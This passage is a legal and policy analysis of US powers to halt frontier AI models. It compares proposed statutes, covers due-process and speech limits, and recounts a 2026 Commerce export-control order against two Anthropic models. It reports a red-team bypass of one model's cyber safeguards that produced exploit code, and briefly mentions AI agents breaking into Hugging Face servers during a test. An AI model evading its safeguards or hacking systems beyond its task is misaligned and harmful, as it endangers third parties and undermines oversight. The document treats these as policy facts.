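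Congress has used both approaches for dangerous workplaces. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration who finds an imminent danger in a factory can warn the workers and urge the employer to act, but the government needs a federal judge's order to stop the work.

Going to court first is slower, though perhaps not by much in an obvious emergency. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order lasting up to 14 days within hours, without hearing from the other side. The department would still have to prepare sworn evidence and find a judge, and even a few hours could matter if agents are already breaking into other companies' servers. The delay would be much longer if the judge wanted to hear expert witnesses before deciding.

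Commerce also has more technical knowledge. Its testing body, CAISI, has examined frontier models before release, while most judges have never had to assess a safety evaluation. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, but probably not on the first night. However, an official who has spent days investigating a model may become attached to a theory about it, and explaining the evidence to an outsider is a good way to find flaws in that theory.

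The AEGIS approach may protect secrets better, even though courts normally work in public. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" in a hearing, with no exception for intelligence sources or informants. An employee who warned the department about a model could therefore be exposed to their employer. A judge, by contrast, can seal the file and, in some circumstances, examine sensitive evidence privately. Congress could give the Secretary's hearing officer a similar power and have an independent lawyer see the secret evidence and challenge it on the developer's behalf.

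A judge is much harder to use for political ends than the Commerce Secretary, because federal judges have life tenure and the president can dismiss the Secretary at any time. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, so having to consult that official is a weak check. An administration that wanted to punish a company would have to persuade a judge that the danger was real. Anthropic has an interest in this protection because the government restricted its models in June, but other developers would benefit too.

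A law could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary halt a model for up to seven days and requiring a judge's approval for a longer halt. In the earlier example, a wrongful halt would cost the developer $210 million before a judge considered it, compared with up to $1.35 billion under the FRONTIER Act. The government could still act within minutes of discovering an attack.

### Due process and acting before a hearing

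The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and this protects companies as well as individuals. Courts usually decide what process is due by applying the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits before holding a hearing where he could present evidence in person. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against him, partly because he could have a full hearing later and recover any money wrongly withheld.

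A developer has a large interest in running its model and, unlike Eldridge, could not recover its losses. The risk of a mistake is also considerable, because safety tests are immature and officials may have only a few hours of computer logs. Even a short telephone call might reveal that they had blamed the wrong model. The government's interest in preventing mass casualties is about as strong as any interest can be, but a call takes little time. Due process would therefore probably allow the Secretary to act without a hearing when there is no time for one, but not merely because skipping it is convenient.

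The Supreme Court upheld the power to issue this kind of order in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The law in that case required inspectors to stop surface mining immediately, without waiting for a hearing, if it endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief, receive an answer within five days, and then go to court.

The FRONTIER Act's procedures after an order are more vulnerable. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court allowed the immediate suspension but held that the law violated due process because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. The trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. Similarly, a developer that applied for a hearing on day 10 could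 wait until day 40 of a 45-day order.

In response, the government would cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court upheld the suspension of a bank president even though the law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and the decision. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found reason to believe the charge. Under section 8, nobody outside the department has to agree that there is a danger, and the official who issued the order also decides whether it was justified. A court would probably uphold the 30-day deadline in a complicated case, but it might be less tolerant of an order that lapsed without any independent review.

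### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

The First Amendment could impose stricter limits, but nobody knows yet how far it protects AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised the question in June after the export-control order against Anthropic's models. A developer could argue that a model's answers are the developer's own speech, as articles are a newspaper's, or that users have a right to receive the answers. The government could reply that it is regulating what a machine does.

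The courts have not settled whether halting a model restricts protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that a law banning the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it affected protected speech. The Court still upheld the law because it served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

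How strictly a court would review a halt probably depends on the danger behind it. If the Secretary halts a model because its agents break into computers, the order targets conduct, and a court would probably apply a test like the one in *TikTok*. If the Secretary halts a model because it explains how to make a pathogen, the order depends on the content of the model's answers, and courts usually review such orders much more strictly. The government could still win, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling reason, but it would have to show that no narrower restriction would work. The FRONTIER Act's partial orders would make that easier to show.

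Procedure matters more if a halt counts as a prior restraint, which is an official ban on speech before it happens. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must promptly go to court and prove its case, and that any ban before the court's decision must be brief. The AEGIS draft would meet most of these requirements because the government has to start the case. The FRONTIER Act would not, because a developer might wait 45 days and would then have to sue. The Court does not require the *Freedman* safeguards for permit rules that don't depend on the content of speech, so an order against hacking agents would be legally safer than one against dangerous answers.

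A seven-day limit on orders issued without a judge would be much easier to defend under *Freedman*, and Congress would not have to guess how the courts will classify a model's output.

### How aviation reviews an emergency order

The FAA can immediately suspend or revoke a pilot's or airline's certificate if it decides that safety requires it. The certificate holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. Congress added this review in 2000, and the board must complete it within five days. If the board finds no emergency, the holder can use the certificate while the rest of the case continues. The board must decide the full appeal within 60 days of the FAA notifying it of the emergency, and the loser can go to court.

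| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AEGIS Act draft | FAA emergency order against a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge | FAA |
| First independent review | After a final order, which may come as late as day 45 | Before the halt | Within about a week, if requested |
| Who provides it | Federal district court | The same judge | National Transportation Safety Board |

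The five-day review works because the board decides only whether the FAA can justify acting before a full hearing, and does not have to settle everything the pilot or airline did. An AI law could likewise have a reviewer decide only whether the regulator can justify halting a model before a full hearing. There is no AI equivalent of the safety board, so the reviewer would have to be a judge with a technical adviser, at least for the first few years.

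The five-day review does not apply when the FAA grounds an entire type of aircraft, which is closer to halting an AI model. Affected companies can instead go straight to a federal appeals court. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX this way on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. An emergency order can therefore last 20 months if the problem is difficult. This supports allowing renewals, as long as someone outside the agency can review them.

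The FAA's earlier mistake was to let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. It told pilots how to respond if the same fault occurred. In December 2018 it estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash killed 157 people while Boeing was still working on new software. The FAA already had the power to ground the aircraft, and a faster appeal would not have helped because there was no grounding order to appeal.

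The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. An independent verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to respond. The Act would not let anyone else start the process, and neither would the AEGIS draft, as far as press accounts show. Congress could require the Secretary to decide on each referral within a few days and explain any refusal in writing to the congressional committees.

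## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June 2026. The department withdrew it before any court decided whether it was lawful.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. By 12 June the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

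That Friday evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered a customer in Canada, a foreign student in Boston and some of Anthropic's researchers. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary or set an end date. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

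The order also cut off allies. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, was evaluating the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and intense talks followed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organisations. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government had approved its users.

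Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

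DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made several commitments, including to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's own list covers much more than the bypass, including earlier government access to new models and a significant allocation of computing power for government research. Anthropic presents the new commitments as its own proposals, but it was badly placed to refuse a request while its best products were off the market.

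### Two accounts of the bypass

The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. He said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

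Anthropic said the bypass was narrow. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company wrote that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

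Sacks and Anthropic were partly measuring different things. Sacks described what a user could make Fable 5 do despite its safeguards, while Anthropic described what an attacker would gain by using it instead of another model. Anthropic's comparison is more useful for deciding whether to halt the model, since switching off Fable 5 does little good if eight other models offer the same help. But officials could reasonably fear that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. Anthropic itself says the underlying model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a bypass that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks.

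Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the government's, and other laboratories could repeat its tests. But Anthropic chose the tests, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. Neither that statement nor the later post addresses Sacks's claim that the company refused to act. If he is right, Anthropic was warned and had a chance to avoid the order.

### A private letter and the law behind it

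Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send privately to a single company to tell it that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. BIS uses these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An order covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

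The letter relied on two provisions. One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain or benefit from an item. The countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

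Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the concern about military intelligence. The government could add that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese officer can open an account from any country. But the same officer could also recruit an American or use a company registered in Delaware, and the letter did not restrict American users.

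Section 744.22 is designed to keep technology away from hostile intelligence services, and BIS also reviews licence applications under it with a presumption of denial. Lutnick explained in his letter how Anthropic could apply, but BIS would have started from the same presumption even if Anthropic had applied to serve a hospital in Toronto.

The other provision was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It suits the method better because it expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export". But those controls apply only to technology that the government has already identified as essential to national security, through a process that must involve several departments and a period for public comment. Lutnick sent the letter three days after the models' release, which left no time for that process, so Commerce would have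 had to show that an earlier identification covered the models.

Section 4817(b)(4) may impose a further limit. It forbids Commerce to control, under that section, any technology that sanctions law exempts, and sanctions law protects the free flow of "informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, however, treats this protection as something the export regulations lack. No court has decided whether an AI model or its answers count as informational material. If a court held that they do, the second of Lutnick's two grounds would fail.

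### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers. A hosted model runs on the company's computers, and users send it questions and receive answers over the internet. They never receive the model's weights or source code, so it isn't obvious that the company has exported anything.

Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil has legally exported it to the country that person comes from. The rule would normally apply to cases such as a foreign engineer reading controlled designs at an American factory.

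Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks the rule fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But a control limited to weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government could argue instead that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown points out that it did not identify which controlled items the models were necessary for.

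The broadest theory, that any access to the running model is an export, is the hardest to reconcile with BIS's past positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if the user receives no technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

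In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes write a law only to remove doubt.

Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce much of a model this way, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be more practical for AI than reverse engineering is for software. Still, distillation takes a huge number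 of questions, so Commerce could have addressed it by limiting heavy use, without barring a foreign lawyer from asking for help with a contract.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought it sounder than the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, but he said it was far from clear that remote use is an export. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used. The later Harvard essay is more doubtful, partly because the regulation Lutnick cited is so narrow. Commerce's case was probably strongest for foreign employees who could handle the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who were nearly everyone the order affected.

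### No stated standard and no outside review

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain the order. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would make it lift the control. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before acting. Five weeks later, two of the signers introduced bills. Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Representative Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

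Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of these points at a hearing in July. He testified that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval. This is a good answer for section 744.22, which mentions no such review, but it is less convincing for section 4817, where the interim controls depend on an earlier identification by several departments.

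After press reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Commerce's own experts considered strong the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

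Commerce had a good reason to keep the bypass technique secret, since publishing it would have helped attackers, but that does not justify withholding the standard. Without it, other developers could not tell whether a similar flaw in their own models would lead to a similar letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the testing arrangements in the president's June executive order, which are supposed to be voluntary.

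The order may already have influenced a rival. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it was a short-term step. Supporters of quick action could count this as a success because the government got a cautious release without a new law, but a company that cooperates because it fears an unexplained order doesn't know how much caution is enough.

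Without a written explanation from Commerce, the government's motives were also hard to judge. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the separate supply chain case that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Her ruling concerned a different department and does not show that Lutnick had the same motive.

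### A lawsuit without a ruling

While Anthropic negotiated, one of its customers challenged the order in court. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," asked the court to cancel the order, and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

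The suit would have been hard to win even if the order was a poor fit for the law. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would therefore have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the order was arbitrary.

Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped the case soon after the government withdrew the order. No judge decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, so Commerce could send another developer a similar letter based on the same theory.

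### The same 18 days under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Commerce might not have been able to halt Fable 5, because even a provisional order would require a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. By Anthropic's account, the bypass fell far short of posing a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. It might have posed that risk if Sacks's account is right, but Lutnick would have had to explain in writing how a single cyberattack could do that much harm.

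If he had managed it, he could have issued a much narrower order. The eventual remedy was a filter that blocks the reported technique and sends those requests to an older model. A narrower order could have required such a filter, or suspended Fable 5's security functions until one was ready, while letting people of every nationality keep using the model for other work.

| | June 2026 order | Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
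|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who loses access | Foreign persons; in practice, everyone | Whoever the order specifies |
| Use by Anthropic's American staff | Allowed | Could be restricted |
| Chance to fix the problem first | Disputed | Required, unless the risk is too imminent |
| Conditions for lifting | None announced at the start | Stated in the order |
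| Time limit | None | 45 days |

The bill would have done less to involve a judge. Suppose Lutnick had issued a provisional order on 12 June and Anthropic had applied for a hearing the same day. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, he would have had until 12 July to rule, and the order could have lasted until 27 July at the latest. Nothing in the bill would have required him to issue a final order, which would have allowed ordinary court review, by 30 June. The whole suspension could therefore have ended before a court had to be available.

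The FRONTIER Act would have left a customer such as Legion worse off in one respect. Legion sued on the eleventh day of the real order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have had to wait until the order became final to make that argument.

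## Whether new legislation is needed

The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without any new law, so it is fair to ask why Congress should pass one. The argument for legislation has three premises:

- Lawmakers wrote the government's existing powers for other purposes.
- Courts read broad claims based on old statutes narrowly.
- Penalties and halt orders need clear notice and limits.

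The argument that a legislature should expressly grant these powers is convincing for orders to halt a model, but less convincing for penalties for false safety submissions, because existing law already covers false statements fairly well.

### What existing law can do

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for existing US laws that could support a system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Their memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concludes that a complete system would need new legislation, but that several existing laws could support parts of it.

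The Defense Production Act, first passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct industry for national defence and, under section 705, demand information from companies. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI used the Act to make developers tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of adversarial testing. Commerce said it had begun requiring these reports by late January 2024.

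Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this objection was weak because safety testing is part of making a complicated product. But they found the order unusual because it required continuing reports, whereas the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry. No court ruled on the question before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A later president could require the reports again if Congress keeps renewing the Act, which it does for only a few years at a time.

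The Defense Production Act's penalties are relatively weak. Wilfully refusing to answer the government's questions carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and prosecutors would have to charge a false answer under the general false-statement law, 18 U.S.C. 1001. Halting a model would require an aggressive reading of Title I, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. An administration could try to reserve advanced chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

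Export controls can cut off a model's foreign users, although it is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. They cannot require a developer to file a safety report, but a company that wants a licence must support its application, and wilfully lying in one can bring up to 20 years in prison. The regulations also exclude software published without restrictions, so the Commerce Department generally cannot use them against models with public weights.

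The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, and demand sworn reports about them. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden's order used IEEPA to support a proposed rule that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. An administration could go further and forbid a developer from selling access abroad until its model passed a safety evaluation. But it would struggle to use IEEPA to stop a dangerous test inside an American company, because there may be no foreign interest in the model.

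The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims or omissions that are material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. This definition fits a false public statement about safety quite well, but it fits a confidential incident report badly because no consumer reads it. The FTC usually cannot seek a fine for a first deceptive claim. It must obtain an order against the company and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order, as it did with Facebook.

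The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It has used this power to make companies adopt basic data security, and in several settlements it has required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. It could also use its unfairness power to ask a court to stop a reckless release, but it would have to prove its case.

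Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand written reports to study an industry, even if it suspects nobody of breaking the law. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry suggests that a federal agency can obtain evidence from the whole industry without new legislation.

| Law | Can it compel a submission? | Can it punish a false one? | Can it halt a model? |
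|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Mainly through 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Only on an untested reading |
| Export control | Only from licence applicants | Yes, in an application | For foreign users, if access is an export |
| IEEPA | Yes, on foreign transactions in a declared emergency | Probably | For foreign users |
| FTC Act | Yes | Yes, if it misleads consumers; fines usually need an earlier order | Through a court, and slowly |

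Federal contracts could also require AI developers to submit their test results and agree not to release models that fail an outside review. Bullock and colleagues think courts would probably accept such safety conditions, since the president has wide discretion over procurement. A developer could avoid them by giving up federal business.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is less promising. It allows the president, in a national emergency, to close devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Many computers technically meet that description, but if a president used the section to close a data centre, a court might well decide that Congress did not intend it to be used that way.

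Although these laws were written for other purposes, they can still suit new problems. The FTC, for example, can use the existing definition of deception against a chatbot company that lies to its customers. The serious gap is that none of these laws gives officials a clear power to stop a test inside an American company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in such a test.

### How courts read old statutes

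In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the Environmental Protection Agency had exceeded its powers with a plan to cut emissions from power plants. Much of the reduction would have come from moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The agency had based the plan on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act that lets it set limits reflecting the "best system of emission reduction". The Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency must show clear authorisation from Congress in extraordinary cases of great economic and political significance.

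A licensing system for frontier models based on the Defense Production Act would resemble the plan at issue in *West Virginia*. An agency would be using an old provision in a new way to control a major industry, and Congress has considered bills to do something similar without passing them. In *West Virginia*, a similar legislative history counted against the agency. A temporary order against one model would be a narrower use of power, and a court might not treat it as a major question.

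The Court has also allowed some broad emergency measures. In January 2022 it blocked a federal rule requiring large employers to have staff vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested, but the same day it allowed a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that receive federal money. The health department had long set conditions for those facilities, whereas the workplace safety agency had never imposed anything like the employers' rule. By the same reasoning, an export-control letter that stopped sales to companies linked to China's army would be ordinary for Commerce, but one that cut off every foreigner would not.

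For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency has held it consistently. Commerce has issued advisory opinions that remote use of software is outside export control, which would hurt its case if it later argued the opposite.

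*Loper Bright* may matter less in export-control cases. The Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export-control decisions from that Act's provisions on court review. The government could argue that the older approach, which deferred more to agencies, still applies to those decisions. A challenger would reply that interpreting the law is a judge's job whether or not the Act applies.

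Congress can still let an agency decide details if it says so. Section 3(d) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, tells the Under Secretary to write criteria for when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report. After *Loper Bright*, an agency with an express instruction like this is much safer in court than one that relies on a vague word for its authority.

The most recent major decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The government relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, 6 to 3, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The law lists many powers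 but does not mention tariffs, and the government could not name another statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and two others relied on it, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough to decide the case. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) explains that Roberts saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency powers or foreign affairs, and thought courts should distrust claims of emergency that let a president take over Congress's powers. But Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) points out that this part of his opinion lacked a majority, so lower courts need not follow it in a case about AI and national security.

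The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) finds the doctrine more tenuous after the tariff ruling. The law firm Venable (2026) lists other open questions, including what counts as vast economic and political significance. A developer challenging a halt would therefore be wise to argue mainly from the statute's text.

IEEPA's wording helps the government more in an AI case than it did in the tariff case. The statute does not mention tariffs, but it expressly lets the president "prohibit" the "exportation" of property in which a foreigner has an interest. A ban on exporting a model's weights fits that language fairly well. The authority to ban hosted access is more doubtful, because the user does not obviously receive any property and IEEPA exempts informational materials.

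The second premise is broadly right, but court rulings often come too late to protect anyone. The government collected more than $200 billion in tariffs before it lost in court. Anthropic's models were back on the market before a judge had considered the June order. A company that expects to win after a year may still give in during the first week, so officials can get much of what they want by using a power of doubtful legality.

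### Notice, limits and new penalties

A government cannot fairly punish a company for breaking a rule that the company could not have known about. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters for brief swearing and nudity because the regulator had not given them fair notice that it would treat such moments as indecent. A fine for failing to meet an unpublished AI safety standard would be unfair for the same reason.

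A halt order is different because it usually applies to future conduct and specifies what the company must stop doing. The June letter specified what Anthropic had to stop doing, but included no standard, time limit or way to end the restriction.

Commerce could set such limits without Congress by publishing a regulation that specifies when it will use these letters against AI models, how long a restriction will last and what evidence will end it. Just Security asked for public guidance on the threat and the remedy soon after the order. But the executive branch can also withdraw its own commitments. Biden's reporting order lasted less than 15 months, and in May 2025 Commerce said it would rescind a Biden-era export rule covering AI.

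Only a legislature can create a new crime, raise a fine above the maximum in an agency's statute or give a federal court power to hear a new kind of case. If the penalty for a false incident report should be $1 million a day, Congress has to enact it. The third premise is therefore the strongest of the three, particularly for penalties.

### The case for using existing powers

The best argument for using general authority is that it already exists. Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that federal legislation "may be many months or even years away", and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. If officials learned today that a model was helping someone attack hospitals, they would have to use existing powers.

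An agency with general authority can also update its rules quickly. In October 2022 Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to fall outside the limits and sold the new versions. A year later Commerce restricted those as well, and the new rule took effect within days. If Congress had written the original limits into a statute, it would have had to pass another law to close the gap.

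A new law will probably need support from both parties. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

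These are good reasons to keep general powers and use them for the purposes they fit, but not to rely on them permanently. A new statute can also allow quick action. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order on the day the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. Just Security warned that without wider safety rules, Commerce might be left with one-off private directives. Such directives are fast, but the rest of the industry learns very little from them.

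### How a new law could weaken oversight

A bad statute can leave the government with less power than it has now. Section 3(f) of the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. This is odd because the same section directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which may let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

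Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. If a model needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today, one with the same abilities would need 1.5 × 10²⁶ next year and 0.75 × 10²⁶ the year after. That last model would be just as dangerous, but it would fall below the threshold, and the Secretary could not use section 8 to halt it. The EU handles this better by allowing the Commission to designate a model that falls below the EU threshold. Congress could do the same, or let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold.

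The bill's larger risk is its effect on state law. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside assessment or incident reports. The bill doesn't define "new". California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new because they have applied since January 2026. A developer would reply that any duty beyond those in the federal bill is new, since Congress plainly wanted a single set of rules.

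If the developer won, California would probably lose its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The narrower federal ban would not apply to an executive who carelessly gave a false assurance in an interview. Illinois could lose its mandatory outside evaluations, and the federal audits that replaced them would not cover every frontier developer.

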